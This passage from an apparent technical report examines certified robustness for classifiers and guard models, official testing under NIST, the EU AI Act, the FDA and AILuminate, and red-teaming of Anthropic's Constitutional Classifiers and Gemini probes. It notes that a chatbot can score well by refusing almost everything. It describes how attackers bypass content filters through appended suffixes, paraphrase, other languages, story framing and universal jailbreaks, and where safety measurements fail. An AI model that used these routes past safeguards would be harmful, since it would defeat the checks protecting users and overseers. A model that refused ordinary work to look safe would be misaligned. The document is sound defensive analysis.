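Later methods do much better. Many of them first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, and then classify the result. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to do both jobs. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) trains the classifier on the cleaned images it was most likely to misclassify. *Dual Randomized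 Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to set the noise level for each image. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses a network with two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it needs no noise.

| Study | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1.0 | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 99.9% confidence |
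| Lei and colleagues, January 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 99.9% confidence |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, September 2025 | 74% | 64% | 99.9% confidence |
| Sun and colleagues, December 2025 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 99.9% confidence |
| Hu and colleagues, January 2026 | – | 22.4% | No sampling |

The highest figures in the table are also among the least certain. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, so their 74% has a margin of error of about 9 points. The teams also got very different results for the same older method, which combines an existing diffusion model and classifier. At a radius of 1.0, Lei and colleagues measured its certified accuracy at 41.4%, Sun and colleagues at 52.4%, and Hedayatnia and colleagues at 54%. The teams used different classifiers and settings. The spread of almost 13 points is larger than the improvement of about 10 points that Lei's and Hedayatnia's teams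 each found over their own run of the older method.

A single row in a table of certified accuracies may describe more than one classifier. Cohen and colleagues used a noise level of *σ* = 0.25 for the 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, and *σ* = 0.5 for the 37% at a radius of 1.0. The first classifier cannot certify anything at 1.0, because the largest radius it can certify is about 0.95. An operator has to choose a noise level before knowing how large an attack will be, much as an operator of Qwen3Guard has to choose between strict and loose mode.

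Sun and colleagues designed their method to avoid this choice. A classifier with *σ* fixed at 0.5 certified 64.4% of images at a radius of 0.5 but none at 2.0. Choosing the noise separately for each image lowered the first figure to 60.6% and raised the second to 17.0%. A classifier with *σ* fixed at 1.0 still did better at a radius of 2.0, certifying 24.0% of images.

Certificates without sampling need only one run of the network and avoid the 0.1% risk that a random sample was misleading. But the network has to keep *L* small, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. When Hu and colleagues trained for a radius of 1.0, their network got only 41.0% of unaltered images right. For a radius of 0.14, they reached 57.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 41.2% certified accuracy.

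Smoothing is still slow. On one high-end processor, Lei and colleagues' best model took 1 minute and 41 seconds to certify an image. A rival method with almost the same certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 took 52 minutes.

### Changes, data and labels outside the proof

Changes that few people would notice can fall outside the perturbation set. For example, brightening every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by one level out of 255 is a change of size 1.52, which a certificate of radius 1.0 does not cover. Cropping a photograph, or shifting it by a pixel, can be a far larger change by this measure. The classifier may well handle all of these changes, but the evidence has to come from ordinary tests.

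A certified answer can still be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate only guarantees that the model stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. In a test, the labels show which certified answers are errors. In live use there are no labels, so an operator can tell from the certificate that a decision is stable, but not whether it is correct.

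A certificate for one input is a proof that does not depend on where the input came from, so it remains valid when the data source changes. This is an advantage over a statistical guarantee, which distribution shift can void. But certified accuracy, the share of inputs that are both certified and correct, can fall on new data like any other accuracy figure. Certificates for Epic's sepsis model could have proved that small errors in a patient's readings would not change an alert, but a hospital could not have learned from them that the model ranked its patients poorly.

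The percentage also depends on the quality of the labels. When an ImageNet image has several plausible labels, a stable, sensible answer that differs from the official one counts as a failure. The percentage also varies with the images sampled for the test. With 245 successes in 500, the 95% lower confidence bound on certified accuracy for similar images is about 45%. A careful version of the 2019 claim would therefore include both a proof for each certified image and a statistical bound on the share of similar images that can be certified.

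### Average certified radius

A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable. A guard model that flagged every message would be useless, but it could have a certificate of unlimited radius for every harmful message. Certified accuracy on a mixed test set shows this flaw, because the guard would get every harmless message wrong.

The average certified radius, another common measure, is the mean radius over all test inputs, with wrong answers counted as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach an arbitrarily high average if the tester uses enough noisy copies. The paper compares two classifiers on a test with two equally common classes and *σ* = 1. One always picks the same class, so it is right half the time. The other gives the right answer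 on 90% of the noisy copies of every input, so its majority vote is always right.

| Noisy copies per input | Average radius, always the same class | Average radius, always right by majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the useless classifier always has the larger certified radius. Its votes are unanimous, so its radius keeps growing as the number of copies rises, while the good classifier's radius can never exceed Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9), or 1.28.

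Easy inputs dominate the average for the same reason. When *σ* is 1, raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% on an easy image adds about 0.7 to its radius. Raising *p* from 0 to 76% on a hard image adds the same amount, even though it corrects a wrong answer.

The critique covers ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that trained their own models and claimed the best results to date. Seven relied on the average radius for that claim and did not improve certified accuracy at every radius. The training methods that raised the average also made models less reliable on hard images than simple training with noise did. To show that neglecting hard images can raise the average, the researchers discarded them during training, gave easy ones more weight, and achieved the highest average radius yet on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

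A guard model trained this way could become very stable on blatant requests while missing more of the ambiguous ones. The critique recommends publishing the distribution of *p* over all test inputs instead of the average. Hedayatnia and colleagues still reported the average a few months later, but they also gave certified accuracy at several radii, which shows at which radii a method gains or loses accuracy.

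### Rounding errors that void the proof

Certificates rely on theorems about exact numbers, but computers round. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, show how rounding can make a published certifier fail. They built a toy network with two extremely small weights. Its answer depends on whether the input is positive or negative, so near zero the slightest change can flip it. Because of rounding, the published certifier calculated a Lipschitz bound of 0, which would mean that no change to the input could affect the scores. Their own certifier, which uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof, calculated a bound of about 7 × 10<sup>−12</sup> and did not certify the answer at zero.

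The problem also occurs beyond toy networks. Brau and colleagues describe another demonstration by the same team, in which the flawed certifier approved 98.42% of the MNIST digit test images at a radius of 1.58. Sound certificates would have limited successful attacks to fewer than 2% of the images, but attacks succeeded on more than that.

Some certifiers have a related flaw in how they compute *L*. The power method, a common algorithm for this, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes *L* too small. The radius, which is the margin divided by *L*√2, is then too large. Algorithms that approach *L* from above avoid this error. Low-precision arithmetic is another risk. Hu and colleagues use it to train their two-billion-parameter network with a reasonable amount of computation, but Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of *L* then depends on the arithmetic of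 the whole pipeline.

Testers can catch some of these errors by attacking certified inputs. A single successful attack within the certified radius proves that the certifier is faulty if the certificate involves no sampling, but failed attacks do not prove that the certifier is sound.

### Certificates for text and guard models

A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but every edit to text replaces, adds or removes at least a whole character or word. Changing one word can change what a message is asking for, as when "How do I kill a process?", a harmless computing question, becomes "How do I kill a neighbour?" A filter that provably gave the same answer after any one-word replacement would have to be wrong about one of these questions. Researchers therefore have to choose a perturbation set that preserves the meaning, such as typing errors, synonyms or meaningless text added to a request.

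The architecture of language models is another obstacle. Most guard models are transformers, whose attention layers let each part of a text affect how the model processes the others. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed substitutes that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates of this kind as large as those for convolutional networks, an older design used mainly for images.

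*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora et al., 2025) develops Lipschitz certificates for convolutional text classifiers, measuring changes to a text by the number of insertions, deletions and replacements. On AG-News, which sorts news articles into four topics, certified accuracy was 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two. An attacker trying to get a message past a filter can make hundreds of edits.

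Certificates reach further when the set contains only added text. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who appends a string of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a harmful request. Their method, erase-and-check, works with any filter:

1. Run the filter on the full message.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to 20.
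3. Flag the message if the filter flags any of these 21 versions.

If the attacker added no more than 20 tokens, one of the versions the filter checks is the original request, so the method is certain to flag the altered message whenever the filter would have flagged the original. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the first version of the paper reported a certified detection rate of 93% on harmful prompts, while 94% of safe prompts passed. The proof covers only the effect of the added string. The 93% is the share of unaltered harmful prompts that the filter caught, so it depends on the benchmark like any other detection rate.

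Every extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If the invented filter's 1% false positive rate applied independently to all 21 versions, it would flag 19% of harmless messages. Errors on such similar texts usually coincide, which keeps the real rate lower, but the 6% that Kumar and colleagues found is still high. That rate would produce about 600,000 false alarms in the earlier example of 10 million messages, almost all of them harmless.

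The number of checks rises steeply if the attacker can scatter the extra tokens throughout the message. For a message of 100 tokens, covering one inserted block of up to 20 tokens takes about 1,800 checks, while covering three scattered tokens takes about 167,000.

Smoothing also has a version for text, with random deletion in place of Gaussian noise. *CluCERT* (2025) is one of several attempts to adapt smoothing to large language models. A simple form uses an idea from *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which first applied it to images. The filter sees many random samples of *k* words from a message of *n* words and decides by majority vote. If an attacker replaces *r* words, the share of samples that contain at least one replaced word is

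Δ = 1 − C(*n* − *r*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Only the votes on those samples can change. If *p* is a lower bound on the original share of votes for "harmful", the verdict remains "harmful" as long as *p* − Δ is above one half.

For a message of 100 words, samples of 10 words and a *p* of 90%, replacing four words affects 34.8% of the samples, which leaves at least 55.2% of the votes. Replacing five affects 41.6% and leaves as little as 48.4%, so the certificate covers four replaced words. This requires the filter to recognize a harmful request from ten scattered words nine times out of ten. Smaller samples would tolerate more replacements but make recognition even harder.

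None of these sets contains a thorough paraphrase. A person can ask for the same forbidden information in another language, as a scene in a story or over several messages, and change nearly every word. Operators have to test for these attacks by trying them, for example through red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for ways past the filter. The resulting detection rate is an upper bound, because another successful rewording can lower it.

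## What official testing and approval certify

A developer can calculate a confidence bound or a certified radius without involving anyone else. The third meaning of "certified" needs an outside body with the authority to state that a product meets a written standard or legal requirement. Companies often use similar words for weaker forms of outside involvement, so it is worth separating four things that can happen to a classifier:

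| What happens | What it settles | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A body tests it | Its error rates on certain data under certain rules | NIST runs a face recognition algorithm on its own photographs |
| A body ranks it | Whether it did better than the other entries | The algorithm comes third out of 100 |
| An assessor finds that it conforms to a standard or law | Whether the product and its documents meet listed requirements | A conformity assessment under EU law |
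| An authority clears it for a use | Whether the manufacturer may sell it for that purpose | The US medical regulator admits a diagnostic device |

Testing and ranking involve no decision about whether the product is good enough. An algorithm that comes last has still gone through the test.

### What NIST measures

In 2023, NIST split its face recognition programme in two. According to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms?*, one part, FRTE, tests how well software recognizes people. The other, FATE, covers related tasks, such as estimating age and detecting "presentation attacks", in which someone tries to fool a camera, for instance with a photograph of another person.

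At a passport gate, the software compares two photographs, scores their similarity and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the software matches. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that it fails to match.

Developers score similarity on different scales, so NIST sets a separate threshold for each algorithm to give the same false match rate, and reports the false non-match rate at that threshold. As with the false positive budgets for jailbreak detectors, a threshold gives the chosen rate only on data like the tester's, so a buyer with different cameras or a different population may need a different threshold.

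Accuracy in comparing pairs of faces is also a poor guide to accuracy in searches. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, comparing one face with the 19 million photographs in the UK's Police National Database would produce about 190 false matches. NIST therefore tests searches separately, and its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) distinguishes "investigation", with the threshold at zero, from "identification", with a threshold above zero. The National Physical Laboratory used no threshold when it obtained its near-perfect result for UK police software, so that result applies to investigation.

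NIST's tests are very large. Romine, who ran the NIST laboratory responsible for them at the time, gave figures for two in testimony to the US Congress in January 2020 (*Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*). The 2018 test used 26 million police photographs of 12 million people, and the best algorithms failed in about 0.25% of searches. The 2019 test covered 189 algorithms and used 18.27 million photographs from US government databases. In its one-to-one comparisons, false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With so many photographs, chance can explain very little of a gap that size. The photographs also came from real visa, border and police work, so they resemble what many government buyers will use.

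But NIST tests algorithms, not the whole systems that buyers use. Grother and colleagues expect developers to separate the core code from products such as access control. The test does not cover the camera, the lighting or the person who reviews a match. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) does not require the submitted software to be on sale or in use. Romine likewise described the entries as prototypes that might not be available as mature products. A buyer who looks up a supplier in the results therefore has to check whether the listed algorithm is the one in the product.

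An older version may also be missing from the newest results, because NIST normally runs only each developer's two most recent algorithms on a new set of photographs.

### What vendors may say about their results

Participation is voluntary, but developers who enter a test cannot hide a bad result. Under the agreement, NIST publishes all results with the developer's name, and developers can withdraw only before NIST receives their software. Developers can still submit the best of many versions, but NIST's hidden data limits how much this helps.

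Developers may use their NIST test results for their own purposes, including advertising, but they must state that the results "do not constitute an endorsement" of any system, product, service or company by NIST, and give the address of the test's website. According to the disclaimer in NIST's 2021 report, naming a product does not imply that it is the best available for the purpose. A vendor can therefore truthfully write that NIST tested its algorithm and measured a certain error rate, but not that the algorithm is "NIST-certified" or "NIST-approved".

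Rankings give companies more room to choose which results to advertise. ID R&D, which sells software for detecting presentation attacks, says on its website that it was the top performer in one use case of a 2023 NIST evaluation, and claims more first places than any other algorithm. Both statements can be accurate, but when an evaluation ranks entries separately by type of attack and use case, several companies can come first in at least one category. First place also does not show that the error rate is low enough for a bank. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims of this kind, as it did against the face recognition company IntelliVision.

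### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets accuracy requirements for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as biometrics, hiring and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, such as those on medical devices, and a system can be high-risk because it is part of a product those laws cover. A content filter on an ordinary chatbot would normally be in neither group.

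The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but the rules set no minimum score. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under the European Commission's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.

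The declaration must be more informative than most benchmark claims. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to give both the accuracy the provider tested and the accuracy users can expect. They must also name known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy and, when appropriate, give the performance for specific groups of people. A provider that knew its classifier did much worse on data from new sources probably could not just state "98% accurate".

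"Robustness" means something different in the EU AI Act than in research on certified classifiers. Article 15 uses it for resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and deals with adversarial examples under cybersecurity. A certified radius would therefore be evidence mainly for the cybersecurity requirement, but the Act does not state how large an input change a system must withstand. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually clarify what counts as an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity.

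In most cases, the provider assesses its own system. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control, with no outside assessor, for every Annex III use except biometrics. A company that sells hiring software can therefore declare that the software conforms to the Act without first showing it to anyone. The declaration has legal consequences if it is false, but it is not certification by an authorised body.

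The rule is stricter for biometric systems. A provider that has fully applied official technical standards can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated for the task. If the standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them, and no official substitute covers what is missing, the provider must use a notified body. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

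Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and can run its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. This outside check establishes only that the system meets the requirements, so a buyer still needs the declared error rates to compare two approved products.

None of these accuracy rules applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

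| Rule | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy and robustness, Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Accuracy and robustness, Annex I products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| The same rules, for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems on the market before the rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers can also sell new units of the same model without further assessment, so some systems on sale well after 2027 will have no declared accuracy.

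Guard models matter more for a ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider whose system was not built for this can still break the law if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. The regulation's recitals list prompt guardrails and content filters among the possible safeguards. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The regulation gives no detection rate, so a provider who relies on a filter has to decide which evidence would convince a regulator.

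### An eye-disease classifier and the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a medical device for a stated use. Most diagnostic software enters the market through clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer can use laboratory tests and stored images to show this, and does not always need a new trial with patients. If a low- or moderate-risk device is of a new kind, with no equivalent on sale, the FDA weighs its benefits and risks directly in a De Novo review. Manufacturers can then compare later devices to it when they seek clearance.

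IDx-DR went through De Novo review in 2018. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. The FDA's announcement that April described a study of 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Among the patients in the final analysis, the device detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, or 87.4%. It correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the other 621, so its false positive rate was 10.5%.

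This is much better evidence than a benchmark score because the patients were people the device was meant for, staff took the photographs in ordinary clinics, and the developers had finalized the software before the trial. The sample is still small, however. With 25 misses among 198 patients with the disease, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a sensitivity of at least 83%, with 95% confidence. Precision also depends on how common the disease is in a clinic. In the trial, about a quarter of the patients had the disease, and 73% of the flags were correct. With the same error rates, precision would be 48% in a clinic where one patient in ten has it.

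The FDA's permission covered only adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only a specific model of camera. A clinic with a different camera could not assume that the 87.4% applied.

After a device goes on sale, the manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. It also needs a new review for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already agreed to a plan for them. The FDA can order further studies of some devices, but the basic rules do not require every manufacturer to keep measuring the detection rate in every clinic. Incident reports are a poor substitute for that measurement because someone has to notice an error before reporting it. Patients with a negative IDx-DR result are told to return in 12 months, so a missed case may go unnoticed for a year.

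### AILuminate's safety grades

For chatbots, the closest counterpart to NIST's face tests is AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons founder Peter Mattson argued at the launch that companies had no standard way to evaluate product safety, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). MLCommons sends a chatbot thousands of prompts that invite harmful answers, and several AI models jointly judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules.

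According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the official test uses 12,000 hidden prompts per language, 1,000 for each of 12 types of hazard. Developers can practise on another 12,000 from the same pool. MLCommons tests the complete system, including any guard model, and treats a system as new after any change that affects its answers. An operator that changes the guard's threshold therefore no longer has a grade for the system it runs. MLCommons does not test guard models on their own, so a good grade does not show how much the guard contributed.

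Four of the five grades compare the system with a reference model. The MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* page describes it as a composite of the two best-scoring models with openly available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. If the reference model broke the rules in 3% of its answers (an invented figure), the grades would work out as follows:

| Grade | Rule | Bad answers out of 12,000 |
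| --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | 0–11 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 12–179 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 180–540 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate | 541–1,080 |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Over 1,080 |

A system rated Good could therefore give as many as 540 harmful answers. Its grade can also change if the reference model changes, even if the system stays the same. A chatbot with 240 harmful answers, a rate of 2%, would be rated Good here but only Fair against a later reference model with a rate of 1%.

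"Excellent" has a fixed limit of 0.1% bad answers, but the test can barely confirm that a system is below it. Eleven bad answers in 12,000 is a rate of 0.09%, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.15%. Even if the prompts were independent, a system would need six or fewer bad answers to show a rate below 0.1% with that confidence. The judging models also make mistakes. If they wrongly marked 1% of harmless answers as harmful, a chatbot that never gave a harmful answer would still be recorded as giving about 120 and miss the top grade.

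A system that rarely gives harmful answers is not necessarily useful. MLCommons acknowledges that a chatbot could score well by refusing to answer, although it considers this unlikely in practice. The prompts are single messages, at most moderately deceptive, so the grade does not measure resistance to a determined attacker who tries again after each refusal. MLCommons is developing a separate jailbreak benchmark, but it warned that the judging error rates in version 0.5 were too high for the results to be suitable for high-stakes decisions.

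MLCommons states that its grades show relative safety and do not guarantee that a system is safe or reliable. It is less careful in explaining the grade "Good", which one answer on the same page equates with a competitive level of safety and another with the minimum acceptable level. The grade is based on a comparison with two small models, which does not show that a system is acceptably safe.

### Independent tests in purchasing decisions

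Buyers have good reasons to rely on independent tests. A developer's own figures may come from the best of fifty attempts on familiar data, whereas NIST and MLCommons keep their official test data hidden and apply the same rules to every entry. The differences between entries are also large enough to matter. Romine told Congress that some face recognition algorithms make significantly fewer errors than others, and that people should regard the technology as neither always accurate nor always error-prone. Without comparative results, a buyer would have to guess whether it was getting one of the more accurate algorithms. NIST designed its face tests to help US agencies decide where and how to use the technology.

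Some buyers seem to treat taking part in a test as a qualification in itself. Biometric Update reports that many public and private contracts require a NIST evaluation, or that buyers expect one. NIST accepts any stable software that follows its test plan, so a supplier with a very high error rate could meet this requirement. Buyers would make much better use of the test if their contracts named the algorithm version and set a maximum false non-match rate at a given false match rate.

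Simple grades invite the same mistake. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports that Mattson wanted results a non-expert could understand. A purchasing manager can hardly be expected to study 12,000 test results. But the grade "Good" omits the reference model, the rate of harmful answers and the fact that no skilled attackers took part in the test. MLCommons (2026) has since announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It presents the programme as a way to connect high-level standards with measured performance. "Assurance" sounds closer to approval than "benchmark" does, and two of the backers sell chatbots, so buyers will need to know who decides what counts as a pass.

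The vendors' advertising and the contract requirements show that buyers could easily mistake a test for an approval, but there is little direct evidence of how often they do. If the buyer reads the error rates and confirms that the tested version is the one on offer, an independent test result is still usually better evidence than a developer's private figures, which buyers can misread just as easily and cannot check.

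## What production readiness requires

Even a fair independent test covers only one version of a classifier under the tester's conditions. How well the classifier works in service also depends on the software around it, people's attempts to get past it and the staff who deal with its mistakes. Production readiness covers the whole running system, so the operator needs limits for all of these.

If the invented content filter guarded a chat service, its operator might set limits like these:

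| What the operator has to control | Example of a limit |
| --- | --- |
| Errors on live traffic | The filter blocks at most 0.05% of harmless messages |
| People who adapt | In 1,000 hours, paid testers find no method that works on most forbidden requests |
| Cost and delay | The filter adds at most 5% to computing costs and 0.2 seconds to an answer |
| Failure | If the filter does not respond, the service holds the message and alerts staff |
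| Monitoring | Staff label a random sample of messages every week, flagged or not |
| Human review and appeal | A person answers every appeal within two days |

A benchmark score is evidence for at most the first row. The other rows depend largely on the assumptions that nobody adapts their inputs to the classifier and that the running system behaves like the tested model. Earlier tests could not check either assumption. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a detailed account of a classifier they describe as ready for production, but they use the phrase differently.

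### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, developed guard models called Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the first design, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the answer as Claude wrote it.

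For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and they estimate that 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. In more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming, no reported method got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

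The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it unusable. The team then built a version that used less compute, refused much less often and covered only chemical weapons. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and it added 23.7% to compute use. In an automated test, it blocked 95% of attacks of kinds left out of its training data, compared with 14% for Claude alone. When the team applied the same methods to the original, broader subject, the false positive rate on Claude traffic was about 1.74%.

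The best evidence about attackers comes from the 3,000 hours that red-teamers spent on the prototype, which refused too much. They did not attack the later versions, including the one with the low refusal figure of 0.38%, so the two figures describe different systems. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), keeps these systems separate and claims similar robustness for the updated version only "on synthetic evaluations".

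Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* later reported that participants in a bug bounty, which pays people to break a system, had found one universal jailbreak.

### Shadow deployment and the 0.05% refusal rate

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the next generation. The final version checks each exchange in up to three steps:

1. A probe reads Claude's internal activity while it writes an answer. This costs almost nothing, because Claude has already done the computation.
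2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines the exchange.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 55% on the probe, and refuses if the result is too high.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran this system in shadow deployment, where it processed live traffic and recorded its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

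A shadow deployment runs the classifier on real traffic without letting its output affect users. It measures the flag rate and the compute used without anyone having to label requests. But it can't measure the detection rate, because nobody knows which of the unflagged requests were harmful. It also provides little evidence of how users would adapt to the classifier, since users who are never refused have no reason to reword their requests.

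The flag rate includes correct flags, so wrong refusals made up at most 0.05% of traffic, or 5,000 in 10 million queries. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many flags were correct. Some users, such as chemistry teachers, might meet far more refusals than the average user. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did, and Sharma and colleagues had already found that refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

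Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the two figures measure different things. The older one is an increase in refusals, and it amounts to about 19 conversations in 5,000, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way. It also comes from a system with other thresholds and rules. When the team rebuilt the older two-classifier design for a direct comparison, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. More than 90% of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% was therefore already there before the new design. The main gain from the final version was in cost:

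| System | Serious failures | Red-teaming queries | Refusals in production | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

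The team set the thresholds of the first two systems in the table to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the public collection of real conversations. Both systems then refused less than 0.1% of production traffic, whereas the jailbreak detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues studied exceeded their false positive budgets when they moved from curated prompts to real ones. The two systems' refusal rates differed despite the same setting, at 0.073% and 0.038%. WildChat gave a reasonable starting point, but the team had to measure the actual rates on live traffic.

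### Serious failures in red-teaming

Cunningham and colleagues count a serious failure when an attack gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The older design had 13 such failures in 695,000 queries, or 0.019 per thousand. The classifier that reads the prompt and answer together had 2 in 226,000, or 0.009 per thousand. They present the lower rate as a clear gain in robustness.

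The counts alone are too small to show that the newer classifier is harder to break. It received 24.5% of the combined queries. If both systems were equally easy to break, each of the 15 failures would have had a 24.5% chance of occurring on the newer one, and it would have had two or fewer failures about a quarter of the time. The same calculation for the final version, which had a single failure, gives about 15%.

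Pooling the three newer systems gives somewhat stronger evidence. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, and a result that low would occur less than 5% of the time if they were no harder to break than the older design. But this comparison combines different systems after the results are known. It also treats queries as independent, even though one tester may send thousands of them to develop a single attack.

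The conditions also changed between rounds. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. The systems guarded different Claude models. Better-paid and better-informed testers should find more failures, so the real improvement could be larger than the difference in counts.

The results of testing for universal jailbreaks depend heavily on who does the testing. Four attacks on the older design drew answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail, as did one attack on the single classifier. Bug bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but a footnote in the paper reports that expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

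Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the final version either, in an estimated 1,736 hours. If they were a fair sample of all attackers and every hour had the same chance of success, the Clopper–Pearson bound would rule out only success rates above about one per 580 hours. Ten people working full time would put in that many hours in about a week and a half. Real attackers may be less skilled than the testers, or they may resemble the experts who broke the two-stage version.

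This is still much better evidence than a benchmark score, because people tried to beat this particular system for money. Static tests, which replay a fixed set of attacks, overstate how well a classifier resists people who adapt to it.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to its Gemini models. Such requests can resemble those that security staff and programmers make in their everyday work, which makes false positives hard to avoid. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model.

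The team deliberately set thresholds on validation data drawn from different distributions than its test data. For ordinary traffic, it trained the probes on prompts from one Google product, set the threshold on prompts from another product that had nothing to do with coding, and tested on coding prompts. Some kinds of input appeared only in the test data, including known jailbreaks, attacks rewritten by a language model, and prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

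A random split would have hidden the problem with long prompts:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Standard attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Probe that uses the highest single tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 82.1% |
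| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

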